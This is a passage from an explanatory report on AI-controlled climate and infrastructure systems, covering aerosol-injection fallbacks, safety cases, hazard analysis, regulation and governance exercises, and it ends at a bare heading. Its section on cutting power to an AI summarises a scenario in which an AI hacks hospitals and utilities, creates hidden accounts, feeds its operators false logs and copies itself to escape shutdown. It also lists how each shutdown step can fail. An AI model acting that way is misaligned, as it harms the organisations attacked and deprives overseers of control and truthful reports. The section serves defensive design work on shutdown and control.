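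Some writers, including New Consensus in *Potential risk of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection (SAI)*, call the fuel rule a termination shock that is already happening. Whether it meets Parker and Irvine's definition depends on which estimate of its forcing is right. With the climate response used earlier (1.2 W/m² per degree), a forcing of 0.14 W/m² would eventually warm the world by 0.12°C, about half of it in the first decade, which is too slow to meet the definition. A forcing of 0.5 W/m² would cause about 0.2°C of warming in the first decade, which is at their suggested threshold.

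The rule is only a partial test of stopping SAI. Ship pollution leaves the air within days and acts mainly through clouds near shipping lanes, so the rule is a closer comparison for stopping marine cloud brightening. The pandemic, the Hunga eruption and a strong El Niño (a natural warming of the Pacific) also affected the climate in the next four years, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate. Still, the disagreement suggests that if a small aerosol programme stopped, scientists might argue for years about how much of the later warming this had caused.

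### Designing the fallback

An aerosol programme needs something to take over from the AI before anyone switches the AI off. Four measures cover different lengths of time. These times are rough estimates based on the decay and warming rates above, and the actual times depend on the programme's size and future emissions.

| Measure | What it needs | How long it can run without the AI |
|---|---|---|
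| Frozen injection schedule | A trusted set of orders and someone watching for eruptions | About two to five years |
| Simple feedback controller | Reliable temperature records and correct starting values | Decades, with regular checks |
| Spare aircraft | Crews, airfields, material and separate control software | As long as supplies last |
| Phase-down | A working fleet and a published timetable | About 50 years for each degree masked |

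#### A frozen schedule

A frozen schedule keeps the cooling constant while greenhouse gases continue to rise. If these gases would otherwise warm the world by 0.06°C a year, as in the high-emissions simulations by Kravitz and colleagues, the temperature error passes 0.1°C in less than two years. At 0.02°C a year, it takes five years. An error of this size is similar to natural year-to-year variation, so a short freeze is fairly harmless.

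Which order to freeze matters more. People may have stopped the AI because its latest order was wrong. If that order was double the correct amount, repeating it would take the layer 86% of the way to double thickness within two years. Freezing the average of the past 12 orders would reduce the error to about 8% if only one of them was wrong, but would not help if the controller had been drifting for years. A safer choice is a table of orders that people approved in advance and stored where the AI could not change it.

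A large volcanic eruption would make any fixed injection schedule wrong. Tang and Kemp cite research suggesting that operators would need to cut injections within weeks, and perhaps increase them in the hemisphere opposite the eruption. The table of schedules should therefore include a reduced schedule for each hemisphere, and someone should have the authority to switch to it.

#### A simple controller

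The proportional-integral (PI) controller described earlier is a good long-term fallback because a person could calculate its yearly orders by hand, but it does not protect against a falsified temperature record.

Engineers also have to start the fallback controller correctly, because its steady cooling comes from the running total of past temperature errors. Suppose a programme provides cooling equivalent to a 1% cut in sunlight and the temperature is exactly on target. A newly started controller has no past errors to add up, so it would set cooling to zero, which would itself begin a termination. With the integral gain of 0.9 used earlier, engineers can prevent this by setting the running total to 1.11 degree-years (1 ÷ 0.9), so that the controller's initial output matches the present cooling. Control engineers call this *bumpless transfer*. They should rehearse it, because a fallback that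 passes every test on its own can still fail at handover.

#### Spare aircraft

Software fallbacks cannot maintain the layer if no aircraft can fly. After a three-month interruption, the layer would be at 78% of its former thickness. If a backup fleet then resumed the normal injection rate, the shortfall would shrink from 22% to 8% over the following year. Refilling the layer within three months would take about 1.8 times the normal rate. Temperature responds slowly, though, so there is usually no need to refill it that quickly, and a backup fleet as large as the original should be enough.

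Parker and Irvine acknowledge that a cyberattack might disable a whole programme at once. Spare aircraft would not help if they relied on the same software, so their crews should be able to fly from a printed schedule. Countries with their own backup fleets also need to agree who would fly first, because two full-sized fleets flying at once would inject twice as much as necessary.

#### A phase-down

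Ending the programme for good takes much longer than replacing its controller. Waxman and colleagues propose that any SAI system support a gradual phase-down over "years to a decade", which is long enough only for a small programme. At the response rates that Parker and Irvine cite, a steady ten-year phase-down would let roughly 40% of the masked warming appear within the decade, compared with about 50% after a sudden stop. The phase-down would spread the warming more evenly, but if the programme had been masking 1°C, the warming would still exceed 0.2°C per decade. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) simulates a five-year phase-out and describes it as a rapid stop.

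For a programme masking 1°C of warming, the slower timetable would reduce the cooling by 0.02°C a year for 50 years. This does not require AI, but it does require working aircraft, measurements and a working fallback controller for all 50 years. Removing carbon dioxide from the air could shorten the timetable because there would be less warming to mask.

### Cutting power to an AI system

If an AI system keeps acting after its operators try to stop it, cutting its electricity may look like the last resort. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, conclude that US authorities could not legally do this quickly enough. They describe six increasingly drastic responses and how each might fail:

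1. The developer or operator detects the problem. The AI may hide what it is doing.
2. They disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords. It may have accounts that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may be running on other companies' computers.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building. The operator may refuse or be unreachable, and a court order takes time.
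5. Authorities make network companies disconnect it. They have to reach many companies, and a single missed connection is enough to defeat them.
6. A utility or the government cuts the grid supply. Backup power may keep the computers running, or the AI may move abroad.

The paper's main scenario is deliberately moderate, because in an extreme emergency officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In it, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed AI model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, creates new accounts for itself and starts collecting payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the company false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version and cannot switch it off.

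Even if officials identified the right building, electricity law would slow them down. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that US grid rules were not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, and that the AI might copy itself elsewhere while a court considered the request. On-site generators are another obstacle. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports 12 projects, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity, that would use on-site power as their main supply.

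Disconnecting data centres can also endanger the grid. Savalia (2026) reports in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that in 2026 data centres took about 3 GW of demand off the largest US grid within seconds. Such a drop raises the grid's frequency, whereas load shedding is used when frequency is too low. Grid operators ordered to cut power to several large sites would have to stagger the disconnections or reduce generation at the same time.

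Under a kill-switch proposal that DW reported in July 2026, AI companies would disable or throttle their own systems instead. This would avoid the electrical problems but would work only while the company still controls the model. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out the decision. They accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against an AI that can copy itself faster than officials can act.

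Most infrastructure controllers are much easier to stop than the AI in this scenario. A program that runs a flood barrier, for example, has a known owner and known hardware, and has no reason or means to copy itself. The Brown paper matters more for an operator that gives a general-purpose AI agent access to its control network. Such an operator should be able to block the agent's orders without having to find the agent or switch it off. For example, the pumps, breakers or aircraft could accept orders only through a separate gateway with a physical switch that selects either the AI or the fallback. If the AI has no access to the gateway's settings, staff can remove its control even while copies of it are running elsewhere.

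## The safety case and independent approval

The people who approve an automated system usually did not build it and cannot repeat every test. In many industries they review a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from car-making to healthcare have since adopted them.

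### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use that a reviewer can test, such as "Version 4 of the routing software can safely send diversion orders to crewed cargo ships in winds below 40 knots, while two independent sources agree on each ship's position." The claim "The routing software is safe" is too vague to check. Engineers divide the specific claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly.

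They also have to explain why the evidence supports the claim. For example, 30,000 simulated diversions without an accident support a claim about real ships only if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for AI safety cases because it gave evidence for the claim that a model posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two.

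The last element is a record of doubts. Safety engineers call a doubt that would weaken or invalidate a claim a *defeater*. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if the air is more turbulent higher up. They reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard card that records who raised a doubt, which version of the system it concerns, how engineers dealt with it, what risk remains and what event should prompt another review. For the routing software, one card might record that some ships switch off their transponders, with a note to reopen the question if jamming increases. Gohar and colleagues recommend keeping rejected doubts too, because auditors can learn things from them that are not in the finished safety case. They have tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet tested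 whether reviewers who use them make better decisions.

Some risk always remains, and a named person or organisation has to accept it. In Britain, this risk owner normally has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

### Methods for learned components

Researchers at the University of York have worked out how to build this kind of argument for machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe six stages:

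1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Translate them into requirements that engineers can measure.
3. Collect suitable data and check it.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the trained model against the requirements.
6. Install it and test it with the rest of the system.

Each stage produces part of the argument as well as evidence, and a failure at one stage can require engineers to return to an earlier one. In one example of the second stage, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a rule that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. The method requires considerable documentation, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency braking system, lists 34 pieces of safety evidence.

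AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. A reinforcement-learning controller generates its own data by acting in a simulator, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) applies the data requirements to the simulator. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics and cover the conditions the controller will meet. The aerosol controller that Quan and colleagues trained would have difficulty meeting these requirements, because its simulated ocean had no currents and so could not support any claim about the Atlantic overturning circulation. Imrie and colleagues also want an independent team to write the verification plan.

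The researchers' own example shows why someone should review the requirements as well. One requirement sets the probability that a vehicle will avoid hitting an obstacle at 0.1. They presumably meant a collision risk of at most 10%, but a vehicle that collided on 90% of its missions would meet the requirement as written.

AMLAS assumes that the requirements it receives from the wider system are correct. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system in eight stages. According to *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), SACE is intended for complex but known environments. A busy strait fits this description much better than a stratosphere where aircraft maintain a thick aerosol layer for decades, because scientists have observed thick layers only for a few years at a time, after volcanic eruptions.

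### Integrity levels

"Acceptably safe" also needs a number. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, provides one through four *safety integrity levels*. Each sets a range for the permitted failure rate:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
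| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers work out how reliable a safeguard must be from the accident rate without it and the rate the regulator will tolerate. Suppose routing software would send a ship onto rocks once every five years if nothing checked its orders, and the regulator will tolerate one such accident in 10,000 years. A safety filter must then miss no more than 1 bad order in 2,000, which puts it at level 3. The Maeslant barrier's software was allowed one failed closure in 10,000, so it had to reach level 4. The legal limit for the whole barrier is 1 in 100, on the border between levels 1 and 2.

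Testing whether software meets the failure rates for the higher levels would take too long, so the standard instead recommends development methods that get stricter with each level, such as more thorough reviews and formal proof. These methods should reduce the number of faults, but nobody can show that they produce exactly the rate in the table. They also suit conventional software better than learned models. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 or above.

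Testing alone cannot practically show that an aerosol controller, which runs continuously, meets even level 1. The least strict limit for that level is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take 34 years without a dangerous failure, and level 2 would take more than 340 years. A more practical design applies the strict target to the filter and the fallback, which are simple enough to analyse, and a looser target to the learned controller.

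### How an order can be wrong

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly look for parts that might break. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues, also looks for harm that occurs when every part works as designed, as the load-shedding relays did in Spain. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the control loop, including the people and organisations in it, and examine each order for four kinds of error:

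- The order is missing when the system needs it.
- Someone gives the order when it is unsafe, or the amount or place is wrong.
- The order comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence.
- The order stays in force too long or stops too soon.

Finally, the analysts look for possible causes and write a requirement to prevent each one. For one month's aerosol injection, part of the result might look like this:

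| Error | Example | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No order arrives | The approval panel fails to meet | After a week, crews follow the approved backup schedule |
| Unsafe at that moment | A full injection follows a large eruption | The controller uses averages from before the eruption | An eruption alert switches to a reduced schedule |
| Wrong place | All the gas goes to 30° North | Someone swaps two columns in a file | The filter limits the difference between hemispheres |
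| Too late | The order reflects temperatures from two years ago | A treaty body is slow to decide | The controller flags measurements older than a set age |
| Wrong sequence | A backup fleet starts before the main fleet stops | Two organisations both think they are in charge | One gateway decides whose orders count |
| Too long | Extra emergency cooling continues after temperatures recover | Nobody set an end date | Extra injections expire unless people renew them |
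| Stopped too soon | Aircraft deliver a third of the month's gas | An engine fault grounds the fleet | Crews report the tonnes released, and spare aircraft make up the rest |

The order that stays in force too long is more dangerous than the missing order. Operators can easily make up for one missed month, but the order that stays in force too long was correct when someone issued it, so a check at that time would find nothing wrong. STPA does not estimate how likely any of these errors are, and analysts can still overlook one, but it requires them to consider each kind of error for every order, even when the software has no fault.

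#### When aerosol reaches the power grid

A diagram of the control loop also shows where one system affects another. Aerosol blocks some direct sunlight, so the controller that cools the planet also reduces the output of solar panels. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (Kebrich, Kamp and colleagues, 2025) simulated an injection of 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, enough to cool the world by about 2°C. Potential solar output fell by 0.25% to 4% over the year, depending on the region, and by up to 12% in Northern Europe in summer.

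If a northern grid expects 20,000 MW of solar power on a sunny June day, a 12% reduction leaves it 2,400 MW short. The aerosol layer takes months to build up, so output would fall gradually, rather than in seconds as it does when a power station fails. The more likely problem is that a solar forecast trained on years without aerosol would be too high on every sunny day and for every solar farm at once, so operators would hold too little reserve. They could correct most of the error within weeks by retraining the forecast on new measurements, if they knew the cause.

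Over the longer term, planners could adapt cheaply. Kebrich and colleagues designed fully renewable energy systems for 28 groups of countries, with and without the aerosol. With it, total annual costs changed by between −0.25% and +0.5%, and the designs used somewhat more wind power, transmission and short-term storage. Mexico was an exception because its best design had 165% more lithium-ion battery capacity, although its costs rose by only 0.5%. The study examined which equipment to build, so it provides no evidence about how a grid's controller would perform from minute to minute. Its results also depend on one injection pattern, in which all the gas enters the stratosphere near the equator each December.

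The safety case for the grid's controller should record the assumption that sunlight will resemble that in the training data, and reviewers should reopen the case whenever an aerosol programme starts, changes latitude or stops. The safety case for the aerosol programme needs to claim that grid operators will receive enough warning of these changes.

### Two short safety cases

A safety case for the ship-diversion order could have as its top claim that the software can order crewed cargo ships around a closed strait, with each master free to refuse, without causing more serious accidents than current practice. This is a comparative argument, in which engineers show that a system is no worse than an existing baseline. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this as one type of argument.

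| Sub-claim | Evidence | Can present evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every leg is deep enough and clear of charted hazards | A filter checks each route against the chart | Yes, if the charts are accurate |
| The reason for closing the strait is real | Independent security and traffic reports | Partly, because several reports may share one source |
| Diverted ships will not overload the other route | Traffic simulations and past closures | Partly, because nobody has tested software that diverts a whole strait |
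| The master can refuse a dangerous order | Rehearsals, and legal protection for the master | Yes for hazards the master can see, but not for distant ones |
| Ships can wait safely if the software fails | Waiting areas and drills | Usually, but not within range of an attacker |

Suppose the top claim in the safety case for the injection order is that a controller can set monthly injections for five years, masking at most 0.2°C of warming, without serious harm to any region. Masking 0.2°C would take about 3 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, based on the ratio of injection to cooling in simulations by Kravitz and colleagues.

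| Sub-claim | Evidence | Can present evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| No order exceeds the approved tonnage | Proof and tests of the filter | Yes |
| The aircraft release what the controller orders | Flight records, then satellite measurements of the layer | Partly, because the layer takes about two years to become steady |
| Feedback keeps global temperature on target | Control theory and climate simulations | Only in models |
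| Operators would notice if the forcing were wrong | Satellite measurements of reflected sunlight | No, because the whole programme is below the one-year detection limit |
| The programme can stop safely | Simulated warming after a sudden stop | Yes according to models, for a programme this small |
| No region suffers serious harm | Climate simulations | No, because models disagree about regional effects and five years is too short to measure them |

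The last sub-claim is the one that most people affected would care about, and no test before launch could establish it. A reviewer could reasonably reject the case for that reason, or approve only a narrower claim, such as one covering a one-year injection experiment. More evidence for the first sub-claim would not fix the problem.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends keeping such claims narrow for infrastructure too. It argues that AI should have only bounded autonomy because it can handle uncertainty similar to its training data but struggles with cascading failures. On a ship, a person can take over outside those bounds, but on a grid, control would often have to pass to fixed protection.

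### The rules for AI in infrastructure

European law will not require independent approval for most AI in infrastructure. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will impose duties on providers of AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. Providers must design for human oversight under Article 14, manage risks throughout the system's life, check their data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But under Article 43, providers of these systems assess their own compliance without an outside body. Authorities can inspect them later and impose fines. The Act's list of covered infrastructure does not mention flood barriers, ship routing or climate interventions, and a forecasting tool that only advises operators may not count as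 a safety component.

In the United States, most guidance written specifically for AI is voluntary. In December 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in industrial control systems. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety, monitor the AI and make sure the plant can run without it. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps organisations identify, measure and manage risks, but they only have to follow it if a contract or another rule requires it.

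NERC, the grid reliability organisation, sets binding reliability standards for the companies that run the main North American grid. In the United States, fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards require certified operators, incident reports and documented approval of changes to important software. They apply whether or not the software uses AI, but they do not specify how to judge a model's training data. State regulators oversee most local networks. New York's regulators have begun to audit how utilities use AI, citing new risks to infrastructure from growing dependency on it (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

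#### Carnegie's study

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, spent a year studying AI in US infrastructure. In the resulting report, *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to control its risks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has left them struggling with cyberattacks ever since. AI also depends on infrastructure, including electricity, water and telecommunications, so a power cut could disable an AI system that grid operators need to restore power. The study also predicts that AI will gradually displace workers, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene.

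Pendleton and colleagues recommend that federal and state governments, companies and other organisations act now to apply established practices for reducing the risks of new technology, before AI is so deeply embedded that changes become too expensive. They argue that current investment in AI is large enough to cover the cost.

The study describes AI as becoming essential to managing the grid, which goes further than most of the earlier examples of grid control. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports uses similar to those examples, such as forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first. The recommendation about timing is still sound, because a utility can also come to depend on advisory software once the staff who could do the work without it have left.

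### Approval after launch

Approval should apply to one version of a system in one set of conditions. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired, and they criticise AI developers for concentrating on release.

**Change control** determines how much of the safety evidence still applies after an update. Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, although a system that keeps learning may change without one in ways the provider planned and documented in advance. An easy first check is to give the old and new versions the same recorded inputs. If their commands differ in 600 of 30,000 cases, reviewers can concentrate on those 600. But the recordings will contain few emergencies, so engineers also have to repeat the tests for rare events. An operator that uses a supplier's general-purpose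 model should have a contract that forbids unannounced updates.

**Incident reporting** gives regulators evidence that they could not have had before launch. The AI Act will require providers to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, and most other serious incidents within 15 days. Regulators should also ask for reports of near misses. For example, a monthly count of the orders that a safety filter blocked could show that a controller is deteriorating before it causes an incident.

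**Audit access** is useful only if the operator has kept the right records. An expert quoted by Wilden said that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why. The minimum record would be the measurements, the software version, the original order, any change the filter made to it and the name of anyone who approved it. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. That may be enough for a grid fault, but an aerosol programme would need to keep them for decades, because regional effects can take more than ten years to detect.

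Lee (2026), the chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, makes a similar complaint about missing records in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*. Lee reports that companies with comprehensive monitoring of their industrial networks contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and well-monitored companies are probably better run in other ways, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

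**Withdrawal of approval** is a credible threat only if the operator can manage without the AI. Lee advises companies to keep that ability, partly because an AI supplier might go out of business overnight. If a grid operator can no longer manage without the AI, a regulator who finds a serious fault must either leave the faulty controller running or leave the grid without one. One remedy is for approval to expire every year unless the operator has recently run the system on its fallback for at least a day.

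### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

People who write a safety case are trying to show that a system is safe, so they may overlook evidence that it is not. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the main criticisms of the method, along with poor guidance on constructing the arguments and difficulty expressing uncertainty.

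Flawed safety cases have contributed to deaths. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise and had missed the danger. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over thirty years.

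Feakins and colleagues call such documents "paper safety", and reply that engineers should develop a safety case through risk management during design, not write it to defend a finished product. If they record a hazard early, they can still remove it cheaply. This is a good answer when the developer follows the advice, but a reviewer who receives a finished document may be unable to tell whether the developer did.

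Another reply is to make doubt part of the process, as Gohar and colleagues propose. They acknowledge that people can game this too, for example by recording many trivial doubts and resolving them all. Gaming it would be harder if a separate team that did not depend on the developer for future work had to write the best case against approval. The developer should also state in advance which results would make it withdraw the claim. For the ship-diversion order, this could be a certain number of near misses in a year. For the injection order, it is hard to name any regional result that would appear within five years, which is a strong reason not to approve the claim.

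## Who may set the climate target and order a stop

A safety case can show that a controller is likely to meet its target, but not that the target is right. The aerosol case above assumed a programme that masks at most 0.2°C of warming. Engineers have no technical reason to prefer 0.2°C to 1°C, or to no programme at all, because the choice depends on whose losses count and how much.

### The same temperature, two different rainfalls

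Suppose an aerosol programme injects 10 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, enough to meet an agreed global temperature target, and only the split between 30° North and 30° South remains to be decided. Cooling one hemisphere more than the other pushes the tropical rain belt towards the warmer one. Region A lies on the northern edge of the belt and region B on the southern edge. In this invented example, A keeps its usual rainfall if 6 million tonnes are injected in the south, and B keeps its usual rainfall if 4 million are. Each region loses 3% of its usual rainfall for every million tonnes above or below that amount.

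A designer could give the controller this reward, where s is the southern injection in millions of tonnes and w is the weight on region A:

−[w(s − 6)² + (1 − w)(s − 4)²]

The reward is highest when s = 4 + 2w. Suppose A has 80% of the two regions' people and B has 80% of their economic output.

| Weights based on | w | Injected south / north (million tonnes) | Rain lost in A | Rain lost in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
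| Population | 0.8 | 5.6 / 4.4 | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Economic output | 0.2 | 4.4 / 5.6 | 4.8% | 1.2% |

Both controllers hold the same global temperature, and both could pass every proof, filter and trial described so far. A controller whose reward counts only the worst-affected place, as Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold proposed, would split the injection evenly, and each region would lose 3%. Choosing that reward is also a value judgment, because it gives no extra weight to the larger number of people in A.

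A real negotiation would be harder because nobody knows the equivalents of the 6 and the 4. Lazard (2026) notes in *Planetary Power* that in some regions climate models disagree even about whether rainfall would rise or fall. A government could accept the weights and later find that the injections harmed its farmers.

Governments would also have to choose a target temperature. SAPEA's *Solar radiation modification* (2024), a review by European science academies, lists possible aims including slowing the warming, holding today's temperature, and limiting a temporary overshoot while emissions fall ("peak shaving"). If countries inject particles without agreeing on an aim, the one that wants the most cooling largely sets the temperature for everyone, because the others cannot remove the particles it injects. Economists call this the free-driver problem.

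### The law as it stands

Nobody wrote a treaty for SAI, although several agreements touch on it.

| Agreement | What it does | Why it does not settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Modification Convention (1977) | Bans hostile use of techniques with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | Allows peaceful use |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | Obliges countries to act against activities likely to cause harm by changing the ozone layer | Sets no limit on aerosol, and its Montreal Protocol does not restrict sulfur dioxide |
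| Decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity (2010) | Asks countries to avoid geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is enough science and effective global control | Is not binding, and exempts small controlled studies; the United States is not a party |
| Amendment to the London Protocol (2013) | Would regulate marine geoengineering | Is not in force, and concerns material placed in the sea |
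| Paris Agreement (2015) | Sets temperature goals | Does not mention solar geoengineering |

Customary international law also requires states to take reasonable care not to cause serious harm to other countries. A country that blamed a drought on an aerosol programme would struggle to use this rule, since the effect on local rainfall can take decades to detect.

No international body has the job of approving or halting a programme. The UN Security Council could order a stop if it judged the programme a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members could veto the order. Those members include some of the countries most able to run a programme. The International Court of Justice can tell a state to pause while the court hears a case, but only if it has jurisdiction over the dispute.

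The major UN meetings of autumn 2026 do not appear to have filled this gap. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) announces nearly 50 decisions but does not include geoengineering among the scientific topics it highlights, which range from invasive species to synthetic biology. The climate conference in Antalya ended in November without agreement on its main decision. Governments have also proposed two resolutions on solar geoengineering at the UN Environment Assembly but adopted neither, according to Lazard.

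#### National and local rules

Mexico's government announced in 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments, after an American start-up released balloons there. Scientific American's *It's Time to Engineer the Sky* describes a planned launch that moved from Mexico to the United States because the Mexican government forbade it.

The US states of Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned climate interventions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026), which opposes such laws, counts 70 bills in 29 states during the latest legislative session, of which one passed. Florida's law forbids releasing substances within the state to change the weather, climate or amount of sunlight, so it also covers cloud seeding. These laws can end local experiments, but they cannot protect a state's residents from aerosol released elsewhere.

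Rainmaker's cloud-seeding test in Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough, which has just under 60,000 people, surprised officials and residents in summer 2026. On 20 October, the borough passed a law requiring anyone who plans weather modification or a climate intervention to disclose the plan and get a permit, or face a fine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) calls this a world first. Several western states have long required permits for cloud seeding, but this law is new because it covers both activities. It is a sensible model for supervising a local test, but it does not show how about 190 countries would approve a global one.

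### What happened when people rehearsed the negotiations

ARIA, the British agency that funds the Safeguarded AI programme, has also paid for exercises on how governments might handle these decisions. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, leads the project with partners including the University of Leeds.

One part of the project produced four scenarios set in 2036. In Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), Trish Lavery explains that the team drew on more than 100 interviews and on workshops with a further 130 people, while 22 experts separately analysed which factors mattered most and how they affected one another. The scenarios assume that emissions stay close to their current path. They involve:

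- an international agreement on restraint that comes under pressure
- a company preparing a large outdoor test
- misinformation that destabilises an Arctic research programme
- a country that accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, when nobody can check

In all four, coalitions, living costs, self-defence or rivalry shaped decisions more than climate science did. The experts consistently paired any defensible use of SAI with faster emissions cuts, and did not find deployment plausible without those cuts. A defensible programme would also need a credible way to end.

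The other part tested people's behaviour. Danielle Young of the University of Leeds and a team that included staff from Queen Mary University of London and Imperial College London ran three two-day crisis simulations. According to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), 35 academics, policy experts, campaigners and practitioners played governments and other organisations, each with its own aims and red lines. None of the three groups agreed on a framework for governing SAI. Strategic competition and sovereignty drove the talks more than climate concerns did. Players representing states used the unclear boundary between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. Participants often overlooked the scientists, especially early on. Countries that could not produce or check evidence themselves were at a disadvantage.

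Kowal (2026), *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny*, summarises a Wired report on an exercise at Queen Mary, apparently one of the three. The exercise began in the present and moved on to 2027 and 2028. The American and Chinese teams refused rules that might limit their own research or help their rival. News of suspicious research flights then led to accusations, and the players abandoned the talks. Delegations left convinced that their rivals had secret programmes, though some of the suspicions were unfounded. Later news of climate disasters barely changed anyone's position.

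The simulations are useful for seeing how talks can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often real talks would. The organisers gave the players red lines and a tense world, so some of the rivalry was built in. Even if the three simulations were a random sample of real negotiations, three failures out of three would be consistent with a failure rate as low as 37%, since 0.37³ is about 5%. BISA's *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), a conference abstract apparently from the same team, describes the method as open-ended and meant for "non-ideal scenarios".

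ARIA concludes that shared research principles, scientific capacity in more countries and better monitoring could be starting points for cooperation. ARIA has an interest in this conclusion because it funds research on climate cooling, but the false accusations in the Queen Mary exercise support its point about monitoring.

### Particles that carry a label

A May 2026 proposal would make some accusations checkable. *From Particles to Policy*, by Yahav, Spector and Kushnir of Stardust and Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman, suggests replacing sulfate with manufactured solid particles that carry two labels. The public label is a mixture of trace elements or isotopes that identifies the production batch. The hidden label comes from the factory's materials and processes, and only a coordinating authority and approved laboratories would know it. Someone who copied the public label would probably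 get the hidden one wrong.

States would agree on a permitted range of cooling and calculate the actual cooling from measurements of the particle layer. If the cooling was outside that range, laboratories would examine sampled particles to find out who was responsible.

Suppose countries A, B and C agree to provide 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 W/m² of cooling, or 1.0 in total, but measurements show 1.1. Among 1,000 sampled particles, 455 come from A, 364 from B and 181 from C. If the particles are equally reflective and the sample is representative, B is providing 36.4% of 1.1, or 0.40 W/m², a third more than it promised. The margin of error from counting 1,000 particles is about 0.03 W/m², so chance is unlikely to explain B's excess of 0.10 W/m².

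The proposal has a precedent in nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors track material from production to use. It would also let member states audit a single operator they had jointly appointed. But a country acting secretly could use ordinary sulfur dioxide, which would carry no label. The unlabelled particles might reveal that an outsider was involved, but not which one. The labels also cannot show whether a programme caused a particular drought, and Yahav and colleagues leave open what states should do after finding a violation.

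#### The company's interest

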